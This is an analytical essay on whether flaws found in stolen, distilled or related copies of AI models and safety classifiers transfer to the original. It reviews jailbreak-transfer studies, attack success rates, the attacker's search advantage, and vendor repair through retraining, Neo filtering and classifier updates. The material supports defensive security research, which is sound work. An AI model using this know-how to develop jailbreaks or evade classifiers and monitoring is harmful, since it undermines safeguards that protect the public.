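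The researchers asked the general models to rate answers from 1 to 10. If one answer gets an 8 and another gets a 5, the judge will probably prefer the first in a direct comparison, so a few ratings also supply many comparisons and rankings without further queries. Comparisons inferred this way matched the judges' own about 89% of the time on average. For their queries, the researchers favoured answers that differed from earlier ones, that the clone was unsure how to rate, or that exposed a bias, such as a tendency to give longer answers higher marks.

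The table shows how often a small clone with 1.7 billion weights agreed with three of the judges on one of the study's two question sets.

| Original judge | Exact score | Within one point | Better of two answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 36.1% | 61.0% | 78.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 45.0% | 67.0% | 81.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 54.0% | 73.3% | 87.0% |

These are good results for such a small clone, but the new method contributed less to the last column than it seems to have. A clone of DeepSeek V4 Pro trained on randomly chosen queries already picked the same answer as the original 82.9% of the time. The method helped much more with GPT-5.4, where a clone trained on random queries matched the original 42.3% of the time.

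Sun and colleagues mention safety filters as one use of such judging, but they didn't copy a filter. A filter that only allows or blocks a request should be easier to copy than a judge that scores on a ten-point scale, because its output is simpler. But the researchers wrote their judges' instructions and saw every score, while an attacker can't read the rules that a vendor's classifier applies. When the service turns down a request, he may not know whether the classifier blocked it or the model refused. He also learns most from requests close to the line between allowed and forbidden, and he could lose his account for sending them.

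Overall agreement is an especially poor measure for a filter. If a filter blocks 1 request in 100, a copy that allows everything agrees with it 99% of the time but is useless for finding forbidden requests that get past it. The attacker needs a copy that makes the same mistakes as the filter on forbidden requests, and the study didn't test for that.

The Proofpoint case shows that outsiders can copy a filter when the vendor reveals its scores. Explanations may also help them. When GPT-5.4 gave its reasoning along with each score, the clone's agreement on which of two answers was better rose to 88.6%. A vendor that gives neither scores nor reasons makes its classifier harder to copy, but attackers can still see whether a request got through.

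What an attacker can learn from each kind of copy, if he has no other source of information, is as follows.

| Copy | What its holder can do | What a flaw in it reveals about the original | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen weights | Compute gradients, run unlimited trials, inspect activations | The vendor's model had the same flaw at the time of the theft | Whether the flaw survives classifiers, monitoring, account checks, hidden instructions, tools and later updates |
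| Distilled clone | The same, on a different model | The original may have the flaw, most likely on inputs similar to the queries used for copying | All of the above, and how the original refuses if the clone didn't learn its refusals |
| Open relative | The same, without theft or queries | The original may have the flaw if it comes from shared tokens, data or training | All of the above for stolen weights, and flaws in anything the two models don't share |
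| Copied screening model | Test in private which requests it blocks | The real classifier may let the same requests through | Whether the main model would comply, and whether monitoring would catch the attacker |

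## Whether flaws found in a copy exist in the original

An attacker who finds a flaw in a distilled clone or an open relative can't assume that the original has it too, as he could if he had stolen the vendor's own weights. How often the original has the same flaw depends on whether he searches a clone or a relative.

Suppose the invoice company's model has 10 blind spots, a fraudster's clone has 50, and they share 8 (these numbers are invented). The clone has 80% of the original's blind spots. But the fraudster searches the clone, and only 16% of the blind spots he can find there (8 of 50) also exist in the original.

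If O is the set of inputs on which the original fails and C is the set on which the copy fails, the share of the original's flaws that the copy inherits is |O ∩ C| / |O|. The share of the copy's flaws that an attacker can use against the original is |O ∩ C| / |C|, which equals the inherited share multiplied by |O| / |C|. A weak clone with many faults of its own can therefore inherit most of the original's flaws even though few of the inputs that break the clone also break the original.

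The argument that a copy exposes its vendor holds only if a large share of the flaws found in the copy also exist in the original. Papernot and colleagues measured this share for digit readers, and Wallace and colleagues for translation services, by preparing attacks on a copy and trying them on the original. In other experiments, researchers start with the original's flaws and look for them in the copy. This can show that flaws spread through copying, but not how often a flaw that an attacker finds in the copy also exists in the original.

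Both shares also need a baseline, because even models that never learned from each other have some flaws in common. If 15% of the flaws in an unrelated public model worked on the invoice company's service, and 16% of the clone's flaws did, the clone would have given the fraudster almost no advantage over the public model.

### Flaws that pass from the original to the copy

*What Knowledge Gets Distilled in Knowledge Distillation?* (Ojha, Li and colleagues, 2022) compared three image classifiers: a teacher, a student distilled from it, and an independent student trained without it. The researchers altered 5,000 photographs to fool the teacher, which worked about 85% of the time, and showed the successful ones to both students. With one pair of network designs, these photographs fooled the independent student 44.2% of the time and the distilled student 48% to 52% of the time, depending on the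 distillation method.

Copying increased the overlap, but most of it existed without copying. To check whether distillation had made the student easier to fool in general, the researchers prepared another set of pictures on a network unrelated to the teacher. These pictures fooled distilled and independent students about equally often, which suggests that the extra failures came from the teacher. The effect disappeared when the teacher was a transformer, the design behind most language models, and the student was a convolutional network, an older design for images. An attacker who doesn't know the original's design could run into the same mismatch.

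These students differed from an attacker's clone in two ways. They learned from correct labels as well as from the teacher, which gave them a chance to unlearn some of its mistakes. But they could also match the teacher more closely, because they learned from its probability for every category or from its internal activations, and a closed service may reveal neither.

The students saw none of the altered pictures during training. Ojha and colleagues think they inherited the failures because a teacher's outputs reveal how close each picture lies to the line between two categories, and a student that matches those outputs ends up drawing a similar line. Their test with colours supports this. They trained a teacher to ignore changes in colour, and it gave the same answer before and after such a change 92.5% of the time. The figure was 71.3% for an independent student and 82.1% for a student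 that copied the teacher's probabilities. Copying therefore closed about half the gap, even though the student was trained without any colour-altered pictures.

The high baseline fits older results. In *Universal adversarial perturbations*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016) found that a single, barely visible alteration could make a network misclassify most natural photographs, and that the same alteration also worked well on other networks. One explanation, from Ilyas and colleagues (2019), is that networks learn features that help predict the answer but are easily disrupted by tiny changes to the input. Two companies that train on similar data may therefore end up with the same fragile features even if neither copied the other.

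Some flaws seem to belong to a particular model and its copies. A vendor who suspects that a rival has copied its model can look for inputs that its own model gets wrong in a distinctive way, then check whether the rival's model makes the same errors. If unrelated models don't make them, a match is unlikely to be chance. Lukas and colleagues call such inputs conferrable adversarial examples. Such tests depend on errors that pass to copies but to hardly any other model, and these are the errors that would make a clone more useful to an attacker than a public model.

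However, the vendor searches its own model and picks the inputs that suit the test. A match shows that the original and the clone have some errors in common, but these may be a small share of the clone's errors. An attacker who has only the clone can't tell which of its errors came from the original.

### Closed models built on public ones

In one arrangement, the attacker benefits when flaws pass from teacher to student. Companies often build a model (the student) by taking a public network (the teacher), adding a new final layer for their own categories and training only the last few layers. The early layers of the closed product are then identical to those of a network that anyone can download.

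*With Great Training Comes Great Vulnerability* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2018) showed how this exposes the product. Each layer of such a network receives only the output of the layer before it. Suppose the company left the first ten layers untouched, and an altered photograph of one person produces exactly the same activations at layer ten as a photograph of another. The later layers then receive the same input for both pictures, so the company's model must give both the same name, however the company trained those layers. An attacker can use the public network to make such a picture without querying the company's model.

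In practice the match is only approximate, because an attacker can't change the picture much without the change being noticed. The researchers still found the weakness in models that recognised faces, irises, traffic signs and flowers. They also found ways to identify which public network a closed model came from, and a defence that blocked the attack and hid the model's origin.

Companies have a strong reason to build models this way, since it can make them accurate with little training data. In one of the researchers' examples, a model learned to recognise 65 people with 93.47% accuracy from ten photographs of each, because it started from a public network trained on 2.6 million photographs of faces. The same design starting from random weights did little better than guessing. A company that retrains every layer loses some of this benefit, but an attacker can no longer count on any layer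 matching the public network exactly.

If the invoice company built its forgery detector on a public image network, that network may therefore be more useful to the fraudster than a clone. It is most useful for finding flaws in the early layers, and it can't reveal mistakes that the detector learned from the company's own invoices.

### The first jailbreaks that transferred

The best-known evidence for language models comes from Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*. They used the weights of small open models to compute suffixes, strings of mostly meaningless text that made the models comply with forbidden requests when added to the end. They then tried the suffixes on commercial models of the time, with 388 requests that they hadn't used to compute them. Most suffixes came from Vicuna, an open model trained on ChatGPT's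 answers, and others came from Vicuna together with another open model, Guanaco.

| Target | Request alone | With a suffix from Vicuna | With any of several suffixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.8% | 34.3% | 86.6% |
| GPT-4 | 8.0% | 34.5% | 46.9% |
| Claude 1 | 0.0% | 2.6% | 47.9% |
| Claude 2 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 2.1% |
| PaLM 2 | 0.0% | 31.7% | 66.0% |

These models are long out of date, but the gap between GPT-3.5's attack success rate of 86.6% and Claude 2's 2.1% raised a question that still matters. Zou and colleagues suspected that GPT-3.5 did so badly because Vicuna was in some sense a distilled version of it. If so, Claude 2's rate would be low partly because nobody had tried a surrogate distilled from Claude. They suggested testing this by distilling similar models from Claude and GPT-4 and seeing whether more attacks got through.

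Their own table only weakly supports this idea. Suffixes prepared on Vicuna alone worked about as often on GPT-4 as on GPT-3.5, and nearly as often on Google's PaLM 2, which was not Vicuna's teacher. (PaLM 2 got eight chances to comply with each request, so its rate isn't strictly comparable.) GPT-3.5 was clearly more vulnerable than GPT-4 only when the researchers prepared suffixes on both Vicuna and Guanaco, another open model. A suffix prepared this way worked on GPT-3.5 47.4% of the time, compared with 29.1% for GPT-4, and trying several suffixes widened the gap. The researchers also noted that a filter in front of Claude may have blocked some attempts before they reached the model.

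However, they also found that suffixes prepared on Llama models trained on Claude's answers worked best on average against a group of closed models. A surrogate's training data therefore seems to matter, but an average over several targets can't show whether Claude itself became easier to attack.

Earlier tests had also found that attacks transfer between language models, some of them related. According to Zou and colleagues, Jones and colleagues tested a set of three-token prompts that made GPT-2 produce toxic text and found in 2023 that about half also worked on davinci-002. OpenAI made both models but published only GPT-2's weights, so the experiment resembles using an open model to attack a closed relative.

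*Model Extraction and Adversarial Transferability, Your BERT is Vulnerable!* (2021) studied extracted copies of services based on BERT, a Google model that companies adapt to tasks such as judging whether a review is favourable. According to the paper, preparing an attack on the extracted copy can make the attack more likely to fool the original. At the time, researchers had done little research on this for BERT services, or on whether attacks would still transfer if the copy and the original had different architectures.

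### Distillation on harmless answers

In *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) ran a test close to the one Zou and colleagues had proposed, using open models as the originals. Before distilling anything, they looked for a pattern in how jailbreaks carried over between 20 Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 500 million to 70 billion weights. They applied 33 known jailbreak techniques to 313 forbidden requests, which gave 10,329 inputs, and collected ten answers to each input from every model, about two million in all.

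A grading model scored each answer from 0 (refused or useless) to 1 (fully helpful with the forbidden request). The average of the ten scores measured how strong a jailbreak was on a given model, and the highest measured whether it could succeed at all.

To measure how similar two models are, the researchers gave both the same 10,000 harmless prompts and recorded each model's activations about four fifths of the way through its layers. For every prompt, they found the 100 other prompts whose activations lay nearest to it. A request for a soup recipe might have other recipes as its neighbours in one model and shopping lists in the other. If G is the set of all prompt-and-neighbour pairs in one model and G′ the set in the other, the similarity is

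m = |G ∩ G′| / |G ∪ G′|.

Two models with identical neighbours score 1. If the models share s of every 100 neighbours on average, the formula becomes m = s / (200 − s). Two models that arranged the prompts at random would share about 1 neighbour in 100 and score about 0.005. The measure compares only which prompts lie nearest to each other, so it works for models with different numbers of weights. Because the prompts are harmless, it also doesn't depend on what either model refuses.

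The researchers then measured how well a jailbreak's strength on one model predicted its success on another. They used the AUROC, which is the probability that a jailbreak that works on the target model was stronger on the source model than one that fails on the target. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance. They calculated it for all 380 pairs, counting each direction separately, and averaged the two directions.

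A jailbreak's strength predicted its success well for every highly similar pair of models. Its predictive value varied among less similar pairs, some of which also shared jailbreaks. The relationship was tighter among models with at least 14 billion weights.

A jailbreak that is strong on a similar model is therefore more likely than a weak one to work on an attacker's target. The AUROC doesn't show how likely, because it measures how well strength on the source model ranks the jailbreaks, not how many of them work on the target. It would still be high if only 1 in 100 worked, as long as that one was among the strongest on the source. Angell and colleagues also averaged the two directions, so this part of the study can't show whether attacks transfer from copy to original as easily as from original to copy.

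The distillation experiments do test the direction an attacker needs, from copy to original. In three pairs of models from different families, the researchers trained a student on its teacher's answers to 52,000 harmless instructions. They never sent the teacher a forbidden request. To keep the student from forgetting how to refuse, they added 5,120 refusals the student had written before training.

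| Teacher (the original) | Student (the copy) |
|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 8B | Qwen-2.5 7B |
| Qwen-2.5 7B | Llama-3.2 3B |
| Gemma-2 27B | Qwen-2.5 14B |

In the last pair, similarity rose from 0.28 to 0.42. By the formula above, the two models went from sharing about 44 of every 100 neighbours to sharing about 59. The other pairs gained 0.10 to 0.12. Most of the increase came early in training, so an attacker might not need all 52,000 answers to get it.

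Jailbreaks also transferred better. The researchers attacked the teacher with those of the 10,329 inputs that were strong on the student, and with new suffixes they had prepared on the student. Both kinds worked better against the teacher after distillation than before, in all three pairs and at every cutoff for a strong jailbreak. The researchers chart these gains but give no overall figure.

A distilled clone that has lost the original's refusals is poorly suited to testing jailbreaks. Angell and colleagues partly avoided this problem by using students that kept their own refusals, which did not come from the teacher. The students still became better surrogates for the teacher. A vendor that watches for forbidden requests would not have noticed, because the attacker would have sent only harmless ones.

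The researchers conclude that jailbreaks exploit the way models represent text, not isolated gaps in their safety training. If two models represent prompts in similar ways, the same disguised prompt is likely to work on both. The distillation results fit this explanation because similarity and transfer both rose, though the increases didn't closely match. The researchers attribute the mismatch to measuring similarity at only one layer. Comparing a student before and after distillation also can't show whether a change came from its particular teacher or would have followed any further training. A control like Ojha and colleagues' pictures from an unrelated network could help distinguish the two.

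For the new suffixes, the researchers used the best version of each student saved during training. If they picked it by how well its attacks transferred, an attacker could do the same only by first trying attacks from several versions on the live service.

The originals in these experiments were also far easier targets than a leading commercial service. All of them had published weights, and none was protected by a separate classifier. The largest teacher had 27 billion weights, about a hundredth of Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion. The researchers distilled each pair once, with one set of training choices, and tried one method of preparing new attacks. So the study shows that training a copy on harmless answers can make it a better surrogate, but it doesn't show that attacks developed on such a copy would work against a model such as Claude or GPT-6 Astra.

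Distillation had almost no effect on similarity within one family, for example from a Llama-3 model with 8 billion weights to one with 3 billion. Angell and colleagues expected this because vendors often distil their small models from larger ones or train both on the same data. They reported this result only for similarity, not for transfer, but an attacker who already has a small open model from the same vendor may gain little by distilling the original into it. That would fit Liu and colleagues' finding that a vendor's own small model agreed with the original more often than any clone did.

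### Jailbreaks that fail on close relatives

*Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* (Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues, 2024) reports much less transfer. A vision-language model takes pictures as well as text. The researchers altered a picture until the model that received it complied with many different forbidden requests. Across more than 40 open models, they always jailbroke the one they attacked, but the same picture had little or no effect on any other, even one with the same language model or image-processing part.

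Even a picture prepared against eight models at once jailbroke only those eight and no model outside the group. Schaeffer and colleagues found transfer only between nearly identical models.

One experiment used four models that started from the same weights and differed only in that three had seen additional training data. A picture made for the fourth raised the others' rate of harmful and helpful answers from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with about 87.5% on the fourth itself. Nothing transferred between two models that had the same starting weights when one was trained in two stages instead of one.

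Training the same model for longer on the same data also removed most of the attack's effect. The researchers prepared a picture on a model that had gone through its training data once. After the model had gone through the data three times, it gave harmful answers about 40% of the time with the picture and about 30% of the time without any attack.

If these results held for every kind of attack, clones would be little use to attackers, since a clone trained on a model's answers resembles the original far less than these models resembled each other. But Schaeffer and colleagues also found a way to make the attack transfer. When they prepared a picture on eight close relatives of the target, it worked on the target almost as well as a direct attack, except when the target was the model trained in two stages. Someone who stole several saved versions of a model might therefore do better than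 someone who stole one. Training eight clones on the original's answers may not have the same effect, because the clones could resemble each other more than they resemble the original.

The researchers say their failure doesn't prove that no transferable image attack exists. Their task was also hard, because each image had to work for many different requests.

Attacks made of text don't always transfer either. Angell and colleagues cite *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal* (Meade, Patel and Reddy, 2024) as evidence that transfer is inconsistent, especially against models with heavy safety training. This may be partly because an attack can fit its surrogate too closely. Zou and colleagues found that transfer improved during the first half of their search for a suffix and then got worse, even though the suffix kept improving on the models they were using. An attacker who tests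 only on his copy wouldn't notice that transfer had got worse.

*Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* identifies three statistical properties that correlate with successful transfer, one of which concerns the forbidden request before a suffix is added. If some requests are easier to get through than others, two experiments that use different lists of requests can produce very different transfer rates for equally good attacks.

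Schaeffer and Angell probably reached different results partly because they used different kinds of attack. Many of Angell and colleagues' 33 techniques use ordinary language, such as hiding a request in a story or giving the model a role to play. These may work on any model that can interpret the text. Schaeffer and colleagues used gradients to fit their pictures to the weights of the particular models they attacked, so it is less surprising that the pictures didn't work on other models.

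The jailbreaks most likely to carry over from a copy to the original rely on meaning, and an attacker can develop those on any capable public model. The jailbreaks for which an attacker most needs the original's weights, or something very close to them, fail most easily on a slightly different model. This weakens the argument that copies are dangerous. The best evidence that a clone can still help between these two cases comes from Angell and colleagues' suffixes, which are also fitted to one model's weights but transferred better after distillation.

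### When a jailbreak counts as a success

The measured transfer rate depends on which answers count as successes, and a lenient rule can account for most of it. Some researchers use a program that looks for stock refusal phrases, such as an apology, and counts any answer without one as a jailbreak. In an invented example, if the original refused 130 of 200 disguised requests, gave vague or useless answers to 60, and helped with 10, the program would report a transfer rate of 35%, although only 5% of the attempts gave the attacker anything useful.

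Angell and colleagues found that weaker grading models often marked an answer as a successful jailbreak because the model hadn't refused, even when the answer contained nothing harmful. They switched to a stricter grader that also checks whether the answer helps with the request. This check matters more for jailbreaks than for most tests, because disguising a request enough to avoid a refusal can also confuse the model. For example, a model may comply with a request written in code or a rare language but give a useless answer.

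Lenient grading also spoils the search on the copy. If the attacker's grader accepts useless answers, his list of promising jailbreaks will be full of attempts that never worked even on the copy, and he will lose accounts on the live service trying them. A careful attacker can avoid this by reading the answers himself, but that takes time and expertise and isn't feasible for a million answers.

A jailbreak's measured success rate also depends on how many times the researchers tried it. Models choose their words partly at random, so the same jailbreak can fail once and then succeed. For nearly one in five of the inputs that Angell and colleagues tested, the ten answers ranged from complete failure to complete success. Their measure of transfer counts the best of the ten. A jailbreak that works on 10% of attempts will work at least once in ten attempts 65% of the time, so one paper could report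 10% and another 65% for the same attack. Counting the best of ten is reasonable for a vendor who wants to know the worst case, but an attacker has to send all ten requests, and the vendor may notice them.

The rate of harmful answers after transfer should also be compared with the rate without any attack. Schaeffer and colleagues' models gave harmful answers 15% to 30% of the time without an attack, according to their grader, so a rate of 40% after transfer can mean a gain of anywhere from 10 to 25 points.

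### What a transfer rate is worth to an attacker

Even a low rate can be enough, because an attacker with a copy can search much longer. Suppose that 1 input in 100,000 triggers a certain flaw. An attacker who can make only 1,000 tries on the live service has a 1 − 0.99999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1%, chance of finding it. If a copy has an equally rare flaw, the attacker can run a million tries on the copy in private and has a more than 99.99% chance of finding that flaw.

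He then tries ten candidates from his private search on the live service. If each has a 20% chance of working there, the probability that at least one works is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%. If each has a 2% chance, the probability is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or 18%. So even if 98% of his findings fail on the live service, ten attempts based on the copy give him about 18 times the chance of success that 1,000 blind attempts would. Without a copy, he would need about 20,000 live attempts to reach 18% and about 223,000 to reach 89%.

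This calculation assumes that the ten candidates succeed or fail independently, which they often won't. A million tries at a rate of 1 in 100,000 produce about ten hits, but all ten may come from the same flaw. In that case they all work on the original or all fail, so at a 20% transfer rate the attacker's chance is 20%, not 89%. To reach 89%, he needs ten different flaws, so he would have to keep searching after finding the first one and recognize when two hits have the same cause.

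The other simplification is comparing the copy with blind attempts on the live service. An attacker can also search a public model in private, so only the copy's higher transfer rate should count as its advantage. At the rates Wallace and colleagues found for Google's translation service, ten independent candidates would give the attacker an 85% chance of at least one success with the copy and a 60% chance with a public model.

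## Whether the vendor can repair a flaw in time

If the fraudster's copy leads him to a flaw that the invoice company's model shares, he can profit from it only until the company fixes it. Day 0 is the day he gets the copy. If he finds the flaw on day f, the company learns of it on day ℓ, and the repair takes r days, he can use the flaw for ℓ + r − f days. If that number is zero or negative, the company has fixed the flaw by the time he finds it.

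As an invented example, suppose an attacker would need 60 days to find a flaw on the live service. If the company notices his odd scans on day 40 and needs 14 days for the repair, it finishes on day 54, six days before he would find the flaw. With a copy, he might find the flaw by day 10, and the company might not learn of it until a customer complains about a forged invoice on day 100. The same 14-day repair then ends on day 114, after he has had 104 days to use the flaw. The repair has gone from 6 days early to 104 days late. His faster search accounts for 50 days of that change, and the company learning later accounts for the other 60.

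A vendor usually learns of a flaw through monitoring, a report or the damage it causes. *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards* (Kovacs, 2026) describes a system for business customers that combines automated monitoring for misuse with a policy of not retaining their data. Such monitoring may catch an attack on the live service, but it can't detect an attacker testing the attack on a copy. A vendor that keeps no requests also can't search old ones for an attack it has just learned to recognise.

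Delay can also hurt the attacker, because his copy stays the same while the vendor keeps changing its model. If each update has a 20% chance of removing a particular flaw, the flaw has a 33% chance (0.8⁵) of surviving five updates. A criminal can use a flaw immediately, but a state that saves one for a crisis would need several flaws or a newer copy. Updates protect against some attacks better than others. Schaeffer and colleagues' image jailbreaks lost most of their effect when the target model trained for longer, but other attacks can survive complete retraining.

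### Recovering after a leak

Shan, Ding and colleagues (2022), in *Post-breach Recovery*, studied what a vendor can do once an attacker has its model's weights. Collecting new data and training a replacement may take too long. One of their datasets, photographs of skin lesions, took 20 years to assemble. A replacement may also have the same flaws. The researchers designed versions of image classifiers to differ from each other, but attacks prepared on a leaked version still worked on the next one 86.6% of the time.

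Their system, Neo, therefore tries to recognise the attacks that carry over. To make a new version, the vendor trains the model from scratch on its usual pictures plus some unrelated, computer-generated ones labelled with the existing categories. One version might learn to call a certain kind of generated picture a cat, and the next might call it a truck. Customers never send such pictures, so accuracy on ordinary ones fell by less than one percentage point. But the extra training changes how each version responds to unusual inputs, including adversarial ones.

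After a leak, the vendor retires the leaked version, puts a new one into service and adds a filter. The filter runs every input through both versions. An attacker has adjusted his picture until the leaked version is almost certain of the wrong answer, and the new version is usually less certain, even if it makes the same mistake. If p₁ is the probability that the leaked version gives to the new version's answer, and p₂ is the probability that the new version gives to it, the filter calculates

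d = ln(p₁ / p₂).

For a harmless picture, the two versions have about the same confidence, so d is close to 0. The filter flags a picture when d exceeds a threshold, which the vendor sets based on how many harmless pictures it is willing to flag by mistake. In one test, d was around 1.62 for attacks, so the leaked version gave the wrong answer about five times the probability that the new version did.

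Shan and colleagues tested Neo on four tasks, including recognising faces and types of skin cancer, against three methods of attack. After one leak, the filter caught at least 99.3% of attacks while flagging 5% of harmless inputs. When false alarms were limited to 1%, it caught at least 98.9%. An invoice company that checks 10,000 honest invoices a day would get 500 false alarms a day at the first setting and 100 at the second.

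Repeated leaks weaken the filter. Someone with several leaked versions can prepare one attack that works on all of them, but it fits each version less closely than an attack made for that version alone. After seven leaks, d had fallen to 0.60, which means the leaked version assigned the wrong answer less than twice the probability that the new version did. The filter then caught 81% of attacks. The researchers considered a vendor recovered if no more than 20% of attacks succeeded. By that standard, Neo withstood about 7 to 11 leaks, depending on the task and the attack, while existing methods they adapted for comparison withstood fewer than two.

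The 20% limit is lenient on the vendor, because an attacker who gets five tries can expect to get through about once. The filter also has to run every leaked version on every input, which raised the processing time for one set of photographs from 13 to 91 milliseconds after seven leaks. Since all those versions are on the same server, a thief who first breaks in after the seventh leak gets all of them.

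Shan and colleagues also tested Neo against attacks designed by someone who knows how it works. In one test, they made their attacks fit the leaked version less well. Fewer than 36% of these worked on the new version, and 37% of those got past the filter, so at most about 13% succeeded overall. The researchers expect someone to find a better way around Neo.

Neo assumes that the vendor notices the leak and that the attacker cannot get a very similar model elsewhere. It also assumes that the attacker has at most a small part of the training data and can only send queries to the new version. The assumption that the vendor notices is the hardest to rely on, since a careful thief will try to leave no trace. The assumption about similar models fails if someone has published a closely related one.

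A vendor can't put an extracted clone in the filter because it doesn't have the clone's weights, but its own retired version may work instead. In another test, the attacker trained a model by querying the leaked version, then used that model to prepare attacks. The filter, which contained only the leaked version, still caught more than 94.9% of them after one leak. This test covered the two tasks on which the imitation was good enough to be useful. On the other two, fewer than 2% of attacks transferred. A vendor that suspects extraction could therefore treat the version in service at the time as if it had leaked.

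Researchers don't seem to have tested a comparable system for language models in this way. Training each version from scratch would be far more expensive with language models, and so would running every leaked version on every request. Neo's signal may also be missing from many jailbreaks. A suffix computed from the leaked weights might affect the leaked version more strongly than its replacement, as an altered photograph does, but a jailbreak in ordinary language isn't fitted to one set of weights.

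### Retraining the model

A vendor that knows about a flaw can train the model on examples of it. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) examined how well this worked for the Go program KataGo after researchers had found that it could lose a large ring of stones. In December 2022 KataGo's developer set 0.08% of its training games to start from positions with such rings, and later raised the share to a few tenths of a percent. The retrained program defended well against the original attack.

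The researchers then trained new attackers against the repaired versions and tried two defences of their own. In one, they trained an attacker and then retrained KataGo against it, repeating this for nine rounds. In the other, they replaced the convolutional network with a transformer, in case the network's design had caused the weakness. The table shows how often new attackers won. More look-ahead steps make the defending program stronger.

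| Defence | New attack | Defender's look-ahead steps | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring positions in training, December 2023 version | A trick that makes KataGo give away two stones | 512 | 91% |
| Ring positions in training, May 2024 version | A larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and retraining | A long ring | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of attack and retraining | A ring around a small group of stones | 65,536 | 42% |
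| Transformer network | A ring around small groups on a crowded board | 65,536 | 78% |

So KataGo was still losing to rings seventeen months after the first repair. A person who understands the trick finds all these shapes about equally easy to defend against, but the program seems to have learned each shape more or less separately. Training on rings also didn't protect it against the two-stone trick, which works differently.

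The attacker that used the two-stone trick needed only 6% as much computing as KataGo's own training, and the one that used the long ring needed less than 5%. However, the defences made some attacks harder. The long-ring attacker won only 4% of games when the defender looked 4,096 steps ahead.

Repairing a known flaw took even less computing. During the nine rounds, each retrained version soon beat the latest attacker in over 95% of games, and finding the attacks took 18 times as much computing as training against them. For a vendor, this makes r short compared with the time it takes to find a flaw. Tseng and colleagues nevertheless think attackers have the advantage, because an attacker needs only one variation that the defender hasn't anticipated.

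These results are less discouraging for a vendor whose attacker has an old copy. The new attackers trained by running the repaired program's network, which someone with last year's weights can't do. Attackers trained against earlier versions rarely beat the later ones. The fraudster would have to steal the weights again, extract a new clone or test his variations on the live service, where the company can see him. But the company can only retrain in this way against flaws it knows about, and it may not know about one he found in private.

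Tseng and colleagues also suggest defences that update a program while an attacker is still learning how to beat it. This could help against an attacker who practises on the live service, but not one who practises on a private copy.

### Changing an outside classifier

A vendor that screens requests with a separate classifier can change the classifier without changing the model. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) describes one such revision. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, its classifier blocked almost all biology questions and passed them to a less capable model. Anthropic chose this broad block because Fable 5 could have helped someone develop a biological weapon, and a more precise classifier would have delayed the release by weeks or months.

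Anthropic then spent several weeks rewriting the rules that define what the classifier should block. It asked experts inside and outside the company for comments, prepared new training data from the revised rules, retrained the classifier and checked that it still generally caught harmful requests. The update, announced on 7 August, reduced the number of biology questions passed to the weaker model by about 85% in Anthropic's tests. Users could ask about lab results or symptoms with far fewer interruptions, but the classifier still blocked professional research in fields such as virology.

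This revision loosened an overly strict filter rather than closing a vulnerability, so it isn't direct evidence of how fast Anthropic could stop an attack. Anthropic's change to Fable 5's cybersecurity classifier is more direct evidence. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company took about two weeks to review a reported jailbreak and train a classifier that blocks it in over 99% of cases, though the classifier also flags harmless coding requests more often. The 99% figure applies to the reported technique, and variations might still get through, as with the rings in Go.

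Together the two revisions suggest that a vendor can block a dangerous subject quickly if it accepts many false alarms, then spend the following weeks working out which requests to allow again. The invoice company could similarly send every invoice with a handwritten total to a human checker until it has retrained its model. It would pay for the extra work, but from the first day the fraudster's forgeries would no longer pass without a human check.

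A classifier also has an advantage over retraining when the attacker has a copy of the model, because he can't privately test jailbreaks against the classifier. But the model's weights may still contain the flaw, so an old jailbreak could work again if the attacker disguises it well enough to get past the classifier.

### The vendor's head start

The vendor can look for flaws in the original model, while an attacker has only a copy. It can work directly with the weights, test the model together with its classifiers, and start before release. SC Media's *Mythos-level Fable model released to public* reports that testers spent more than 1,000 hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards before release and found a handful of successful jailbreaks. The safeguards also blocked every offensive hacking task in tests where no one deliberately tried to evade them, but that is little evidence of how well they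 would stop an attacker who did.

A vendor that tests its model only with single prompts may miss flaws that someone with a copy could find. Kumari's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* reports that an Anthropic research paper of 13 November 2026 criticised tests that use single prompts and count refusals, because a model may stop refusing only as a conversation develops. Microsoft said that one attack that works through such a conversation could get past safety filters in fewer than 10 exchanges, according to Kumari's *Explained*.

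Some vendors also have far more flaws to repair than others. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* reports a total of hundreds of reliable jailbreaks for the two weakest of its four models, and none for the two strongest. If a model has hundreds of jailbreaks, an attacker can switch to another when the vendor repairs one, so how quickly the vendor makes each repair hardly matters.

A vendor can also pay outsiders to report flaws. In the summer of 2026 Anthropic opened a programme for Fable 5 on HackerOne, a platform that companies use to collect reports of security flaws and often to pay for them. Researchers can submit possible cybersecurity jailbreaks there for Anthropic to review. An honest researcher could use a private copy to find flaws, as a criminal would, and report them to the vendor. A criminal is unlikely to report a flaw if he can make more than the reward by selling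 or using it.

Outside reports can also help a vendor estimate how many flaws it has missed. Suppose outsiders report 20 different flaws, and the vendor had already found 15 of them. If outsiders and staff search independently and all flaws are equally easy to find, the vendor has found roughly 75% of all flaws. In practice, the searches are less independent because people tend to try similar things. A flaw that takes a million private trials to find would also probably be missing from both lists, so the true share could be much lower.

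The reporting system may need work, as AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* argues. The article also notes that Russian cybercriminals have already used jailbreaks. If a researcher doesn't know where to send a report, or the vendor doesn't know how seriously to take it, ℓ or r grows even though someone honest found the flaw.

When someone publishes a clone, the vendor can download it, search it for flaws as an attacker would, and try the attacks that work on its own model. This covers less than testing the original, but it shows which flaws the clone makes easiest to find. If the clone is secret, the vendor may be able to build a similar one. A vendor that has identified the accounts used for extraction and kept their requests has the questions and answers that the copier collected. It could train a student model on them and look for flaws that the student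 shares with the original, though it would still have to guess the copier's starting model and training method.

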